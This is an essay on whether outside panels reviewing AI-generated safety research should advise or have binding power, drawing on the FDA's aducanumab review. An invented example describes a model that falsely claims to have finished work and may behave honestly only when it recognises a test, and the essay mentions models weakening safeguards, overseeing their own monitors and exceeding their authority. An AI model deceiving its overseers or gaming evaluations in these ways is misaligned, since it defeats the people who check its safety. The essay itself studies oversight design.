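The aducanumab panel was able to make FDA's internal disagreement public because FDA's statisticians had written their own review. AI companies also have employees who disagree, but US law does not require a record of their objections for outsiders. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI may hear such objections if staff feel safe talking to them.

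With AI-generated research, there may be no dissent to find, because one AI system can design an experiment, run it and write the report without a statistician ever looking at the data. The best substitute is probably the system's log of everything it tried, including results it left out of the report. Such a log could be much more complete than FDA's records of its contacts with Biogen, because software can save every run automatically. But reviewers would struggle to read it all. Bowkis and colleagues expect safety assessments to draw on far more evidence once AI systems produce the research, which will make it harder to notice when several results share a flaw. A panel would probably need to ask for specific items, such as every abandoned run of one important experiment.

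FDA's panels also create a public record. In AI, publication usually requires the company's agreement, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* acknowledges that criticising a published safety case could discourage companies from sharing the next one. Some details, such as ways around a model's safeguards, are also dangerous to publish. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure to balance openness against security and commercial secrecy. A confidential review can still improve a company's work, but customers and other researchers cannot act on it.

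There is some evidence that companies respond to advice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that British and American government testers found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. It also suggests that companies may invest in better safeguards earlier if they expect outsiders to examine them. However, a company can often fix a specific fault and still release its model, whereas the aducanumab panel's verdict implied that Biogen needed another trial, which would have taken years. Decision-makers are probably much more likely to reject advice that would cause such a long delay.

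The panel also gave others grounds to refuse the drug, though most of them relied mainly on the trial results. The AI Now Institute calls doctors and insurers a second line of defence behind FDA, and considers the equivalent in AI immature. A critical review of a public AI product could still persuade a business to buy a different one or an insurer to exclude it from a policy. When a company uses its own model internally, the same company develops the model, judges the evidence, pays the costs and uses the results. Its directors, staff and investors could object, but only if they know about the review, and investors may want the company to use the model as soon as possible.

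The panel did not stop FDA from approving aducanumab, but it may have pushed the agency from ordinary to accelerated approval, which Medicare later treated more strictly. Advice to an AI company could have a similar partial effect. For example, the company might let a model write ordinary code but not let it change the software that monitors it.

### How AI differs from drugs

FDA worked closely with Biogen but did not own aducanumab, whereas an AI company is usually both the sponsor and the decision-maker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy, since rewritten, under which the chief executive and one other officer decided whether to deploy a model. They then had to tell the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before deploying it.

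Large spending commitments make it harder for a company to wait. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years and cannot cancel about 80% of it. The part it cannot cancel averages more than $40 billion a year, which the company would owe even if it paused. Even an honest executive with bills that large has a strong reason to believe a reassuring explanation.

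AI agents also produce results much faster than panels can review them. In Chen's experiment, agents completed a round of research in 48 hours. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took six part-time reviewers three months, long enough for 45 such rounds. But FDA's panels do not review every trial, and a panel for AI-generated safety research could likewise concentrate on the few claims behind a company's most important decisions.

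The DeepMind review took about four person-months, which six people working full time could complete in roughly three weeks. That would fit within Hassabis's 30 days but leave little time for the company to reply and for reviewers to check the reply. According to *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* in The Indian Express, 30 days is longer than today's largely voluntary evaluations but shorter than many regulatory reviews.

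Reviewers with so little time would probably use AI tools, which may miss the same kinds of errors as the system that did the research. The AI reviewers in Kirgis's study found many of the same faults as human graders, but this overlap does not show how well they find errors that people miss.

Reviewers could test a tool by planting errors for it to find. If it found 15 of 20 planted errors (75%) and six real ones, the best estimate would be eight real errors in total (6 ÷ 0.75), two of them still hidden. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. They may be harder, because the errors that remain in AI-generated research are likely to be the ones people miss. A panel would therefore learn more from asking people to repeat a key experiment than from getting a second opinion from a similar AI system.

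Some harms from AI may also be impossible to undo, even if the company switches off the model. By contrast, doctors could stop giving aducanumab, and nearly all the brain swelling in the trials resolved. Barrett and colleagues describe how a model in internal use could weaken a company's safeguards, deliberately or because staff relied on it too much, making it easier for a later model to cause harm. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps judge whether the next is safe, so one mistaken judgement could affect all the later ones.

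Navaie concludes that a safety claim needs stronger evidence when the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse. The same principle allows weaker evidence for much ordinary safety research. For example, if a company tries a new training method on a small, isolated test model and the method fails, the company can delete the model.

### An invented example

Suppose an AI company wants a new model to maintain the software that monitors its other AI systems. The model sometimes claims to have finished work it has not done. An AI research system running on the company's previous model develops a training method and reports that the method removes this deception.

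The research system tested the method in two identically designed evaluations. In each, it trained a fresh copy of the model and counted false claims on 400 tasks before and after training. It also used a probe, a tool that measures activity inside a model, to track a pattern associated with deception.

| | Evaluation A | Evaluation B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims before training | 80 of 400 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
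| False claims after training | 8 of 400 (2%) | 76 of 400 (19%) |
| Fall in the internal pattern | 60% | 60% |

After training, the two copies differ by 17 percentage points, or about eight standard errors if the tasks are independent. Luck in the choice of tasks cannot plausibly explain this. The research system looks for another cause, finds that copy B received a third less training, and concludes that the method works at the full amount.

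Another difference an employee notices is that the files for evaluation A were in a folder called "deception_test", which the model could see, so copy A may have learned to be honest only when it recognised a test. The method may also work on some copies and not on others, because training involves random choices.

The company could test these explanations directly by giving three new copies the full training and three the reduced training, then testing all six with and without the revealing folder name. If each copy takes a day and the company can handle two at once, the experiment takes three days. FDA could argue that patients with Alzheimer's disease could not wait years for another trial, but the company has a much weaker excuse for going ahead without the answer. Experiments on the largest models might take weeks, still far less time than a drug trial.

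Suppose the company asks five outside experts for advice only. They receive the research system's summary but learn about the folder name only if the company shares the files or the employee tells them. If they find out, they might vote 5 to 0 against relying on evaluation A until the company has run the new experiment.

Only the chief executive can act on that vote. If she is undecided, she will probably follow the advice, because getting a clear answer would take only three days. If she has already promised investors that the model will start work this week, she can accept the research system's explanation and ignore the panel. She may not have to tell the board about the vote, and customers can't refuse the model because the company isn't selling it to them.

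Under a comply-or-explain duty, before the model starts work, the company must either run the experiment or publish its reasons for not running it. The chief executive still decides, but directors, employees, outside researchers and any regulator can read the objection and her answer. The duty would be more useful if she also had to state what we should observe if her explanation is right. For example, if copy B failed because it had too little training, fully trained copies should make false claims on about 2% of tasks even without the folder name. Evaluators with access to the model could check that.

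She might instead switch to arguing that the training made the model less deceptive despite the result of evaluation B, because the internal pattern fell by 60% in both evaluations. FDA made a similar switch when it based aducanumab's approval on reduced amyloid plaque instead of slower decline in patients. Her argument would be weak, because copy B had the full reduction in the pattern and still made almost as many false claims as before. But unless the rule gives the panel time to respond to new arguments, the model could start work the day she publishes this one.

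Under a binding hold, the model cannot start this job until the company has run the experiment and the panel has examined the results, so the panel judges new data instead of a post hoc explanation. If the fully trained copies rarely make false claims under either folder name, the panel lifts the hold, and the company has lost three days plus the time for review. If the false claims return when the folder name is gone, the hold has kept the company from trusting a model that had only learned to recognise a test.

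The results could also be mixed, and a cautious panel might keep asking for more experiments. A hold would therefore need written conditions and an end date. The company might try to avoid the hold by calling the model's new use a trial. To prevent this, reviewers would have to see how the company uses its models, and someone would need the legal or contractual power to enforce the hold.

### The case for advice

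A panel that can block a model has to know what evidence it would accept. In June 2026, the US administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, although no law required companies to get approval before a release. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member, argues that this created a licensing system without a standard, in which approval would always be refused because nobody, including the officials in charge, could say what a company had to do. Staff at the government's own AI testing centre had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

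This is a serious warning about giving a veto to an unprepared agency. It is less persuasive against a hold like the one in the example, where the company knows exactly which experiment it must run.

Experts are also scarce. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that most people able to evaluate advanced models work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. An advisory panel needs much the same expertise as a binding one because it has to read the same evidence. A veto mainly makes conflicts of interest matter more, which further reduces the number of suitable people.

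Companies may also share more with reviewers who cannot block their models. METR got access to Anthropic through a voluntary agreement, and the company might have offered less if METR could have blocked a model. A law could compel disclosure instead. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and the models themselves on request, according to Biometric Update. But it is easier to compel companies to produce documents than to compel employees to speak frankly, and reviewers often need both.

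Blocking safety research can be harmful, because a company wrongly stopped from using a good training method may keep using a more deceptive model. A panel can reduce this risk by delaying the model's new job without banning the method. In the example, the company could train the model with the new method immediately, but could not yet use evaluation A as a reason to trust it with the monitoring software. Drug regulators cannot separate these decisions so easily, because most patients cannot take a drug until regulators approve it.

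### The case for binding review

Advice is least useful when the decision-maker is already committed. FDA leaned towards approving aducanumab before Biogen had applied, and it went ahead over the objections of the panel and its own statisticians. An AI company has a more direct interest in going ahead. Hatheway argues that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) adds that aviation authorities do not let manufacturers certify their own aircraft, and that companies' financial reports need an independent audit.

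The possibility of irreversible harm strengthens this argument. The Common Dreams article observes that liability insurance and compensation funds work only if someone can pay for the damage afterwards, which no one could do after a large enough catastrophe. The only useful protection against such a catastrophe is a rule that works beforehand.

The people who run a binding panel can also be committed to an outcome, and outside experts are not always more cautious than insiders. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that FDA's scientists urged caution before the July 2026 panel meeting on peptides, yet the panel supported six of the seven peptides it considered. In October, the health department said it did not intend to act against pharmacies that mixed those six under certain conditions. The vote gave officials support for bypassing their own scientists. If an AI company or a sympathetic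 official chose the reviewers, a favourable vote could similarly help the company dismiss its own employees' concerns.

A hold reduces this risk if the panel can delay a model but cannot order a company to use one. The company's safety staff would keep whatever power they already had to object. But an approving vote could make their objections easier to ignore, so the panel should publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals.

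There is also good evidence that companies sometimes stop without being forced to, despite commercial pressure. Entrepreneur reports that OpenAI held back a new model in the autumn of 2026 after its own tests found that the model was deceptive and exceeded its authority. But a committed company is more likely to go wrong when the results conflict, rather than being bad, and one explanation lets it continue, as in the invented example.

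The case for a binding hold is therefore strongest when a company wants to rely on disputed research to give a model powers that would be hard to take back. Maintaining the monitoring software would be one such power, because a deceptive model could hide its own mistakes and those of its successors. For a model that only drafts reports for employees to check, advice and a duty to publish reasons would probably be enough.
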